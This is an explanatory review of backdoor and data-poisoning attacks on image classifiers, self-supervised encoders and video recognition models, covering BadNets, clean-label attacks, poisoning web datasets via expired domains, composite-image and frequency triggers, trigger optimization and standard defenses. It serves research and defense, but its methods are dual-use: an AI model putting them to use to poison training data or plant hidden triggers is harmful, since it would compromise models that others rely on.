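# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised pretraining and on video recognition models

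## What a backdoor is, and how encoders and video classifiers are trained

A backdoor is a hidden behavior of a trained machine learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger can use it to control the model's output. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognize ordinary stop signs correctly but classify a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

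Researchers described the first such attacks on deep networks in 2017, for image classifiers that learn from labeled examples. Since about 2020, they have extended the attacks to encoders and video classifiers. An encoder is a network that turns an image, text or video into a vector of numbers, called its features. Developers often train encoders on very large collections without labels. A video classifier names the action in a short video. The vocabulary and most of the defenses for both kinds of model come from the earlier work on labeled images.

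### A backdoor in an image classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the attack its basic form. They copied some of the training images, stamped a small patch on the copies, changed their labels to suit the attacker, and trained a network on the clean and stamped images. Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The trained networks gave stamped digits the attacker's label with an error of at most 0.09%, and their error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

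In a harder test on road signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Putting a real Post-it note on a real stop sign also made the network misclassify it.

The network learns to link the patch to the new label because training rewards it for using any feature that predicts the label, and the patch is the one thing that all the relabeled images share. Gu and colleagues found where the road-sign model had stored this rule, in groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

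They reported success with stamped images making up 10% of the training set, but far fewer can work. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as birds, frogs and horses. The training set has 50,000 of these images, 5,000 in each class. The trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3×3 pixels in one corner. If the attacker wants every stamped image to be classified as "bird", then bird is the target class. About 75 stamped and relabeled images were enough for a very effective backdoor. This is a poisoning rate (the share of all training samples that the attacker has altered) of 75 in 50,000, or 0.15%.

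Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If *f* is the model, *T* the operation that adds the trigger, *y* the true class and *t* the target class, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big].$$

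Without the condition after the bar, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced test set of ten classes, because a tenth of the images are already birds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writes the measure without this condition.

Gu and colleagues used a poisoned-label attack (Abbasi and colleagues call it "dirty-label"), which alters training samples and changes their labels to the target class. Its weakness is that anyone who checks the data can see that a frog labeled "bird" is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how well they fit their labels. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 or so that fit worst.

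A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only samples of the target class and keeping their correct labels. Simply stamping the patch on birds mostly fails, though. When Turner and colleagues stamped up to 1,250 images of a class, a quarter of it, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognize a bird without the patch, so it tends not to rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues then distorted the images slightly before stamping them, so that the usual features became unreliable but a person would still accept the label. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes, with no visible loss of clean accuracy. *Narcissus* (2022) later achieved a clean-label attack by poisoning 0.5% of the target class, without knowledge of the other classes' data. The guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards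 agency NIST (2025) still describes clean-label attacks as typically needing more poisoned samples than poisoned-label attacks, and as the more realistic threat.

Papers on clean-label attacks often give the poisoning rate as a percentage of the target class, not of the whole training set. The 0.5% in *Narcissus* is 0.05% of the whole set, and Turner and colleagues' 75 images are 1.5% of a class and 0.15% of the set. With a hundred equal classes, the two percentages differ by a factor of a hundred, so poisoning 1% of the whole set from a single class would take every image in that class.

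Turner and colleagues also found that augmentation can disable a trigger, a problem that recurs in both of the newer settings. Augmentation, which is usually part of training, makes random changes to each sample, such as cropping or recoloring it. Left-right flips and two-pixel crops alone made their one-corner trigger essentially useless. When they put the same pattern in all four corners, augmentation instead raised the attack success rate. They conjectured that augmentation had made the learning problem harder and so pushed the network to rely more on the trigger.

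### Two kinds of attacker

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between attackers who leave poisoned data in public for others to collect and attackers who train a model on poisoned data and share its weights.

An attacker who can only plant data does not control the training and may know little about it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) showed early on that such an attacker can still reach attack success rates above 90% by adding a small number of samples. It was less clear how an outsider would get samples into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed a cheap way to do it. Many web-scale datasets are lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain's registration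 lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, which are stored in the published list. This limits some attacks on models that learn from images and text together. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. These checks also reject images that their owners have innocently resized or re-encoded.

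An attacker who supplies the model has much more freedom. Gu and colleagues consider a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The supplier can change the data, the labels and the training settings, or edit the weights by hand (NIST calls direct tampering with a model "model poisoning"). But the network must keep the architecture the user asked for and do well on the user's own clean test data.

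Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They retrained the last layers of the backdoored US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% on triggered signs for a network without the backdoor. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean signs, which a careful user might notice. Lowering accuracy is a cruder effect than sending every triggered image to a chosen class, but it shows that a backdoor in a shared model can affect tasks its maker never trained it for. In the longer journal version of *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues added that two popular public collections of models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the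 Keras library, had security flaws that could let an adversary swap a model during download.

The distinction matters for defense because a defender who has the training set can search it for planted data, while someone who has only downloaded a model may have nothing to examine except its weights and behavior.

### Pretraining an encoder without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on data without human labels, using a task made from the data itself. Backdoor researchers have studied contrastive learning more than any other kind. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, its best-known image version.

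Each training step makes two random views of every image in a batch by cropping and resizing the image, distorting its colors and blurring it. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the standard set-up, and a small extra network reduces this to 128. Training minimizes a loss function that is low when the resulting vectors are similar for two views of the same image and dissimilar for views of different images. After training, the developer discards the small network and keeps the encoder.

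The loss goes by the name InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It treats the task as a multiple-choice question: given one view, pick out its partner from a line-up in which all the others are strangers. For a view with features *z*, a partner *z*⁺ and strangers *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s(z,z_i)/\tau)}.$$

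Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 to the other view of the same image and 0.1 to each of four other images, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8 and 0.2, and the exponentials are about 6.05 and 1.22. The matching view's share of the total is 6.05 / (6.05 + 4 × 1.22), or 0.55, and the loss is −log 0.55, about 0.59. An encoder that could not tell the five apart would give each a share of one fifth, for a loss of 1.61. At a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities would give a loss of about 0.001, because at a low temperature only the most similar of the other images still affect the loss much. SimCLR's usual batch of 4,096 images supplies 8,190 views of other images for each matching pair. *When Softmax Fails at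 the Top* (2026) still uses this formula as the starting point for refinements.

A network can lower the loss by encoding any property that the two views share and most other images lack, whether or not that property is meaningful. Chen and colleagues found that two crops of an ordinary photograph tend to have the same mix of colors, and a network can match them on that alone, so they distort the colors. A trigger that survives augmentation is also easy to match on, and attacks on unlabeled images exploit this.

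Other methods train the encoder on a different task. In BYOL, introduced by Grill, Strub and colleagues in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), one network learns to predict, from one view of an image, the features that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the other view, without contrasting different images. In principle both networks could succeed by giving the same output for every image, but the paper reports that this did not happen in its experiments. Masked autoencoders, introduced by He, Chen and colleagues in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), hide about 75% of an image's patches and learn to fill in the missing pixels instead of matching two views. CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is contrastive, but it pulls together the features of an image and its caption. It was trained on 400 million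 image-caption pairs from the internet.

An encoder does not output class labels. To get them, the user trains a downstream classifier on the encoder's features, often a single linear layer with the encoder frozen. This takes few labeled examples, which is its commercial appeal. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR with 1% of the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions 85.8% of the time. Saha and colleagues trained their downstream classifiers on 1% or 10% of the labels, and kept those labeled images clean and separate from the poisoned ones. In such an experiment, the attacker plants the backdoor before any labels are introduced, so there are no labels to change. The "attack success rate" is undefined until someone else trains a classifier on the encoder's features.

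Most experiments on poisoned encoders use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. Different papers use different versions of ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues report that half of one class is about 650 images, which implies about 1,300 per class, while *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 500 training images per class. The latter paper's default poisoning rate of 1% equals the size of the entire target class on ImageNet-100 but only a tenth of it on CIFAR-10, so a result on one dataset does not transfer to the other at the same percentage.

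### How a video classifier combines frames

A video classifier usually receives a short clip rather than the whole video. A clip is often 16 to 64 frames long, and each frame is usually cropped. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their models on 32 frames per video in *Look, Listen, and Attack*. At test time, video classifiers commonly process several clips and crops of the same video and pool the predictions.

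An attacker has to allow for this sampling. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, and a 32-frame clip contains about one in eight of them. A trigger in a single frame will often be left out of the clip, and a patch in the corner can fall outside the crop. But the attacker can also hide a trigger in how the frames change over time, which isn't possible in a still image.

Hammoud and colleagues attacked three models that handle time differently. I3D starts from an image network and extends its two-dimensional filters along the time axis, so each filter covers a small block of neighboring frames. SlowFast runs two such networks on the same video, one on a few widely spaced frames for appearance and one on many closely spaced frames for motion, and feeds the second into the first. TSM keeps the two-dimensional filters of an image network, which take less computation. Between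 layers, it shifts part of each frame's features to the neighboring frames, so the filters can detect change over time. Video transformers, a later family, cut the clip into patches and compare patches from different places and times. According to Hammoud and colleagues, they outperform the convolutional models when there is a lot of training data.

The usual test sets are UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which contain short videos of human actions in 101 and 51 classes. Both are small by current standards, so researchers normally fine-tune a model pretrained on the much larger Kinetics-400. HMDB-51 is the harder of the two. Without an attack, Hammoud and colleagues' I3D model reached 93.95% accuracy on UCF-101 and 69.59% on HMDB-51.

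### What the standard defenses assume

NIST cites a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If a trigger always appears with birds, for example, the training set alone doesn't show whether someone planted it or it is a natural feature of birds. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about how poisoned samples or backdoored models are unusual, which is why defenses are best sorted by their assumptions.

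Several defenses search the training set for poisoned samples. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by the network's features and measures how far apart they lie, on the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate groups. Spectral signatures treats poisoned samples as outliers. It finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the samples that lie furthest out along it. SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) assumes that all clean classes scatter around their centers in much the same way. It estimates this scatter with the help of some clean data and flags a class if two centers describe it better than one. All three need labels because they examine the data class by class.

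Anti-Backdoor Learning instead relies on how quickly the model learns poisoned samples. A patch is easier to learn than what a bird looks like, so the loss on poisoned samples should fall faster than the loss on clean ones in the first rounds of training. The method sets aside the samples with the lowest early loss, then trains the model to unlearn them. Li and colleagues confirmed that the loss falls faster on poisoned samples in supervised attacks, in some cases dropping to almost zero within a few passes through the data.

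Neural Cleanse examines a finished model. It is the original example of trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for a small pattern that makes a model behave as if backdoored. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a far smaller change than the rest. This assumes that the real trigger is small and has the same pattern and position in every input. The method also needs a list of classes to try, which an encoder alone does not have.

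STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends a suspect image with various clean ones and compares the model's predictions. Blending obscures the content of an ordinary image, so the predictions vary, whereas a strong trigger should keep producing the same one. Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. It assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign network. It deletes the least active neurons, then briefly retrains the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

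## Poisoning unlabeled images

An attacker who poisons unlabeled data has no labels to change, so the attack has to work through the content of the images. This is possible because a well-trained encoder gives similar features to images of the same class, even though it learns without labels. Images of Rottweilers, for example, end up close together in feature space, and a downstream classifier later learns to label that region "Rottweiler". If the attacker can get the encoder to place every triggered image in that region, the classifier will label them all "Rottweiler", even though its own training data is clean.

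### A patch on images of one class

Saha and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on image encoders in 2021. They picked a target class in ImageNet-100 and pasted a 50×50-pixel patch at a random place on half of its images. The patch was a blurry pattern of colors made by enlarging a random 4×4 grid. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They pretrained encoders on the whole dataset, trained a linear downstream classifier on 1% of the labels, and pasted the same patch on the validation images.

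They used BYOL, MoCo v2 and MSF, three methods that pull two views of an image together. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that compares each view with a stored queue of features from earlier batches, so it does not need SimCLR's very large batches. MSF is a variant of BYOL that also pulls each view toward the nearest neighbors of the other view.

Saha and colleagues counted the patched images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. With Rottweiler as the target, the count was 25 for a clean MoCo v2 encoder and 458 for a poisoned one. For BYOL, it rose from 32 to 966. The validation set has 5,000 images, 50 per class, so 4,950 are not Rottweilers. The attack success rates are therefore about 9% for MoCo v2 and 20% for BYOL.

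Over ten pairs of target class and patch, the average counts were 461 for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, or success rates of about 9%, 29% and 17%. Average clean accuracy did not fall. BYOL's success rate ranged from 6% for "vacuum cleaner" to 74% for "gas mask", and MSF's from 0.3% for "Rottweiler" to 51% for "ambulance". Each class had its own patch pattern, so the effects of class and pattern can't be separated. Together they still don't fully explain the success rates, because the same ambulance patch reached 51% with MSF but only 2% with MoCo v2.

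The backdoor worked better when the downstream classifier was better. With 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average success rates rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF. Using more clean labels therefore does not protect the user.

Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning rate with MoCo v2. At 1%, which takes every image of the target class, the average success rate was 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoor had almost no effect. They suggested that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset, but their test on the full ImageNet gives this little support. They poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler images, a rate of 0.1%, and the classifier assigned only 1,013 of the 49,950 patched validation images from other classes to that class, or 2%. This figure understates the effect, because the trigger moved images toward dog breeds in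 general. The five classes that gained the most patched images were all breeds of dog.

Their explanation is that a rigid patch is easy to match across two views, and since it appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as a feature of Rottweilers. A control experiment in the next section suggests that the patch has to be visible in both views for this to work.

### Composite images

The patch attack requires hundreds of images of the target class. It is also inefficient, because both views of a poisoned image come from the same photograph of, for example, a dog, and the encoder can match them using the dog alone. Later attacks build composite images with the trigger and the target class in separate areas.

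PoisonedEncoder (2022) joins two whole images side by side or one above the other. One shows the target class, and the other is an image the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. Pretraining takes two random crops of each composite, and when the crops land on different halves, the loss pulls the features of those halves together. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the encoder or the other training data. The original attack targeted particular images, not every image with a trigger.

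CorruptEncoder, introduced in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), cuts an object of the target class, such as a dog, out of its photograph and pastes it on an unrelated background with a small patch as the trigger. The attack starts from only three photographs, so pasting them in whole would repeat the same lawn or sofa in hundreds of composites, and the encoder might connect the trigger with the lawn instead of the dog.

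The attack depends on how often one crop shows only the object while the other shows only the trigger. For square crops of side *s*, let *p*₁(*s*) be the probability that a crop falls inside the object, and *p*₂(*s*) the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object. If all crop sizes up to *S* are equally likely, the probability to maximize is

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds.$$

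Suppose the object is 100 pixels square, the trigger is 20 pixels square, and every crop is 60 pixels square. The background is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, with the object at its left end and the trigger in the middle of its right half. A crop can start at any of 140 horizontal positions. At 40 of them it lies inside the object, and at another 40 it contains the trigger and misses the object. Each probability is 29%, and their product is about 8%. On a background 400 pixels wide, most crops show only background, so each probability drops to 12% and the product to 1.4%. On a background 150 pixels wide, the product is zero because no crop fits beside the object.

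Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over all crop sizes, a background about twice as wide as the object works best, and the attack success rate in their experiments also peaked at this ratio. In the best side-by-side layout, the background is no taller than the object, the object is at the edge, and the trigger is in the center of the remaining space.

They poisoned 650 images of a 100-class ImageNet subset, again a rate of 0.5%, and pretrained with MoCo v2. The attack success rate was 96.2% when the downstream task used the same 100 classes, 89.9% for 100 other ImageNet classes, 72.1% for pet breeds and 89% for flowers. On the same four tasks, Saha and colleagues' patch attack reached between 1% and 14.3%, and a version of PoisonedEncoder with a patch trigger between 44.4% and 76.7%. Because the composites include target objects, the rest of the pretraining data need not contain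 the target class.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose localized cropping as a countermeasure. It takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by 20%, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops are then so close together that they both show the object, both show the trigger, or both show neither. This cut the attack success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%, the same as for an encoder trained on clean data with this cropping. It also cut clean accuracy from 61.2% to 56.3%, and accuracy fell almost as much when there was no attack. Removing random crops also stopped the attack but reduced clean accuracy to 31.1%. Contrastive learning gets much of its quality from matching distant parts of an image, and the attack exploits this matching.

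Noisy Alignment is a newer composite attack, which Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, designed to fix a weakness of the earlier ones. A triggered test image also contains something else, such as a panda, and the encoder may respond to the panda more strongly than to the trigger. To see what an attacker would want, split the feature vector of a triggered image into a part of length *a* that points in the direction of the target class and a part of length *b* at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the target class is

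$$\cos = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. If training shrinks *b* to 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.89 with *a* unchanged. So an attacker gains as much from weakening the encoder's response to the panda as from strengthening its response to the trigger.

Noisy Alignment therefore puts the trigger on an ordinary image of another class and places that image next to one of the target class. When one crop shows the trigger on a panda and the other shows a Rottweiler, the encoder can match them only by ignoring the panda. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 84.8% with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 64.8% with SimCLR and 97.1% with SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL without the slowly updated copy. CorruptEncoder's success rate in the same tests ranged from 20.4% to 55.1%. But Chen, Gui and colleagues used about 650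 target-class images, as many as the poisoned ones, while CorruptEncoder's own experiments used only three target-class images.

Composite attacks have had mixed results on small images. With CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 1%, Dai and colleagues found that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder never succeeded more than 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. They attribute this to the target class, "truck", because the pretraining data already contained thousands of real trucks that interfered with the new association. The presence of real target-class images can't be the general explanation, since CorruptEncoder reached 96.2% in a test where the pretraining data also included the target class. Small image size alone doesn't explain the failure either, because Noisy Alignment exceeded 88% in the same CIFAR-10 test. The number of target-class images may matter, but the cause has not been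 established.

### Triggers spread over the whole image

A random crop can miss a patch, which weakens the attack. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1%. Attack success rates were between 33.2% and 53.1% when they placed the patch at random positions. When they always placed it in the lower right corner, where crops often remove it, the rates fell to 10.5–11.2%, about chance.

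If augmentation removes the trigger from one view of an image, detecting it in the other doesn't help the encoder match the two views. Composite images avoid this problem because the target object fills the other view, but an attacker who only adds a trigger to ordinary images needs a trigger that survives in both views.

Their attack, CTRL, uses a trigger that covers the whole image. It separates an image's brightness from its color, leaves the brightness alone, and strengthens a few chosen frequencies in the two color channels. This adds a faint ripple of color, which people rarely notice because the eye is less sensitive to changes in color than in brightness. The ripple repeats across the image, so any crop contains some of it, and flipping the image does not remove it. Converting a view to gray does remove it, but augmentation does this to only some of the views. Li and colleagues added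 the ripple to images of the target class at a poisoning rate of 1%, with these attack success rates:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

For these tests, the ripple on the test images was twice as strong as the one on the poisoned training images. An attacker can do this because only the training images have to pass inspection in a public dataset. The paper's headline attack success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 required a test ripple five times as strong as the training one. In the same experiment, the rate was 36% when the two ripples were equally strong.

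The ripple's survival also depends on which augmentations the victim uses. Li and colleagues used crops, flips, color changes and conversion to gray, but left out blurring, which is part of the standard SimCLR recipe. When Chen, Gui and colleagues reran CTRL with blurring, it reached between 11.2% and 22% on CIFAR-10 and less than 5% on ImageNet-100. Without blurring, it reached between 40.1% and 81.1% on CIFAR-10. This is a serious limitation because an attacker who plants data in public does not know which augmentations the victim will choose.

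When the backdoor works, it can affect downstream tasks that lack the target class. With "truck" as the pretraining target, the model tended to assign triggered images in such a task to classes such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". Saha and colleagues' test on the full ImageNet showed a similar spread across dog breeds.

#### Optimizing the trigger

An attacker can train a trigger instead of choosing one by hand. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed triggers fail because augmentation damages them and because contrastive learning pushes different images apart, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. They therefore optimize the trigger against a simulated victim model.

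Their method alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the attacker trains a stand-in encoder *f* on a dataset that includes the poisoned images, just as a victim would. In the outer step, the attacker adjusts a small network *g*, which adds the trigger to an image, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s\big(f(t_1(g(x))),\; f(t_2(x_r))\big)\big].$$

Here *x* is any clean image, *x*ᵣ is an image of the target class, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are random augmentations, and *s* is the similarity of the two feature vectors. Each round of training changes the encoder, so the attacker repeats both steps many times. The resulting trigger must keep the features of triggered images close to those of the target class, even though training augments the images and pushes their features apart. The trigger is faint because it can change each color value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

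The attacker needs some images of the target class and a dataset for training the stand-in model, but does not need to know which method the victim uses. With 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, a trigger optimized against SimSiam had an attack success rate of 98.6% when the victim used SimSiam, 96.5% with SimCLR and 99.8% with BYOL.

Chen, Gui and colleagues found that poisoning explains only part of these success rates. They applied the optimized triggers to encoders that had never seen poisoned data, and on CIFAR-10 the downstream classifiers still assigned 80% to 90% of the triggered images to the target class. The optimized pattern apparently already looks like the target class to an ordinary encoder, which makes it closer to an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a normal model, than to a backdoor. After correction for this effect, poisoning accounted for only 9 to 18 percentage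 points of the success rate on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, where raw success rates ranged from 31.6% to 77.6%, it accounted for 23 to 47 points.

Sun and colleagues, however, report chance-level success rates for encoders without a backdoor. The disagreement matters for defense because cleaning the training data would not stop a trigger that also works on clean encoders. Evaluations of attacks with an optimized trigger should include that trigger's success rate on a clean encoder.

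#### Keeping the trigger apart from the augmentations

Supervised attacks can use many nearly invisible triggers, such as a slight warping of the image or a photo filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that several of these work well on supervised classifiers but poorly on encoders. They think this is because the triggers resemble augmentations. For example, pretraining teaches an encoder to give an image the same features before and after a change of color. If the trigger is such a change, a perfectly trained encoder cannot react to it. Real encoders are less exact and also learn to ignore many small changes that only resemble the augmentations. In one test, a model built on SimCLR features had difficulty distinguishing warped images from ordinary augmented ones.

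A trigger for an encoder thus has to survive the augmentations, as CTRL's ripple does, but it must also differ from anything they produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained such a trigger. The training rewarded moving an image's hue, saturation and brightness away from those of augmented images, and penalized visible differences from the original. The trigger's average attack success rate was 99.09%, and the triggered images scored 0.98 on a common measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

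In this attack, however, the attacker knows which augmentations the encoder's makers used and retrains the finished encoder directly to give triggered images the features of the target class. This is not data poisoning, and its success rate is not comparable with those of the other attacks. The explanation of why ordinary invisible triggers fail should also apply to poisoned data, but the experiments do not show that the new trigger would work through poisoning.

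### Attackers without labels

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can recognize the target class. This is easy when the class is dogs or trucks, but it may be hard for someone with no training in biology who redistributes electron microscope images. If such an attacker puts a patch on random images, the trigger appears in every class, so the encoder doesn't associate it with any particular one. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead look for groups of images that probably belong to one class.

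Attackers first run all the images through an encoder pretrained without labels. One option is then to cluster the features with the standard *k*-means algorithm and poison images from a single cluster. In a good run on CIFAR-10, 87% of the chosen images belonged to the same class. But *k*-means starts from random positions, and in bad runs the share fell to about 20%.

Their other option, contrastive selection, involves no randomness. To poison *M* images, it considers each image *x* in turn and finds the *M* images with the most similar features, *P*ₓ, and the *M* next most similar, *N*ₓ. It then computes the score

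$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x').$$

The score is high for a tight group with a clear gap around it, and the attacker poisons the group with the highest score. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images selected this way belonged to one class. When the score measured only tightness or only the gap, less than half of the selected images shared a class, and the attack success rate was below 4%.

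With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, the success rate was 74.5% for contrastive selection, 40.3% for clustering and 1.2% for random choice. An attacker who knew the labels and poisoned the same class as contrastive selection did about as well, at 75.0%. With the other three pretraining methods, the success rate for contrastive selection ranged from 50.4% to 73.9%. On CIFAR-10, clustering beat contrastive selection with SimCLR (98.8% to 88.2%) and BYOL, but did worse with the other pretraining methods.

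These results came from a visible patch and high poisoning rates of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100, each equal to about 60% of one class. The attacker also needs a copy of the whole dataset and a way to distribute the altered version. Above all, the attacker cannot choose the target class. Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate afterward for whichever class received the most triggered images. An attacker could therefore make a model unreliable, but could not deliberately make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

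Another attack targets models that have no downstream classifier. Contrastive clustering trains an encoder together with a small network that sorts images into a fixed number of groups. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, argue that this training reinforces a trigger twice, because it pulls the features of two triggered views together and also requires both views to land in the same group.

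They gave each class its own visible patch and poisoned between 5% and 20% of the images. At test time, they pasted the patch of one class on images of another. They measured clustering accuracy, the share of images placed in the cluster that corresponds to their true class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, accuracy on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, fell from 88.4% on clean images to 73.3% on patched ones. On STL-10, another ten-class set, it fell from 76.5% to 10.4%. The same patches lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most half a point, so the larger drops came from the poisoning.

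These numbers indicate that triggered images leave their proper groups, but they are not attack success rates because they don't measure whether the images go where the attacker wants. The paper's threat model assumes the attacker has no labels, yet the experiments use the classes to decide which image gets which patch. Wang and colleagues' selection methods might supply suitable groups without labels. The experiments show that contrastive clustering can learn a backdoor from altered images alone, but they don't establish whether an attacker without labels could plant one.

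### Comparing the attacks

The table gives the success rates from each attack's own paper, on ImageNet-100 unless it says otherwise.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoning rate | What the attacker needs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Saha and colleagues | Visible | 0.5% | About 650 target-class images | 9–29% on average, by method |
| CorruptEncoder, Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Visible | 0.5% | 3 target-class images | 72–96%, by downstream task |
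| Noisy Alignment, Chen, Gui and colleagues | Visible | 0.5% | About 650 target-class images | 65–97% |
| CTRL, Li and colleagues | Faint | 1% | Target-class images | 20–39%; 62–85% on CIFAR-10 |
| Bi-level optimization, Sun and colleagues | Faint | 1% | Target-class images and data for a stand-in encoder | 96–99.8%, partly without poisoning |
| Augmentation-decoupled, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Nearly invisible | None | Control of the encoder's training | 99% on average, several datasets |
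| Contrastive selection, Wang and colleagues | Visible | 0.6% | The whole dataset, no labels | 50–74%, class not chosen |
| Contrastive clustering, Zhou and colleagues | Visible | 5–20% | Class identities, in the experiments | Not measured |

These figures are a poor guide to which attack is strongest, because results for the same attack can vary widely between papers. Four of the papers tested Saha and colleagues' patch attack on ImageNet-100 with BYOL. The attack success rate was 8% in the CTRL paper, 14% in Sun and colleagues' tests, 29% on average in the original paper and 70% in Chen, Gui and colleagues' tests. The amount of poison does not explain the gap, since the two lowest figures came from the higher poisoning rate, 1% instead of 0.5%. Image size may be part of the reason, since the CTRL paper shrank its images to 64×64 pixels. The quality of the downstream classifier may also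 contribute, since Chen, Gui and colleagues' classifier had a clean accuracy of 80%, compared with about 62% in the original. The choice of target class and patch could account for much of the rest, since it moved the original results between 6% and 74%.

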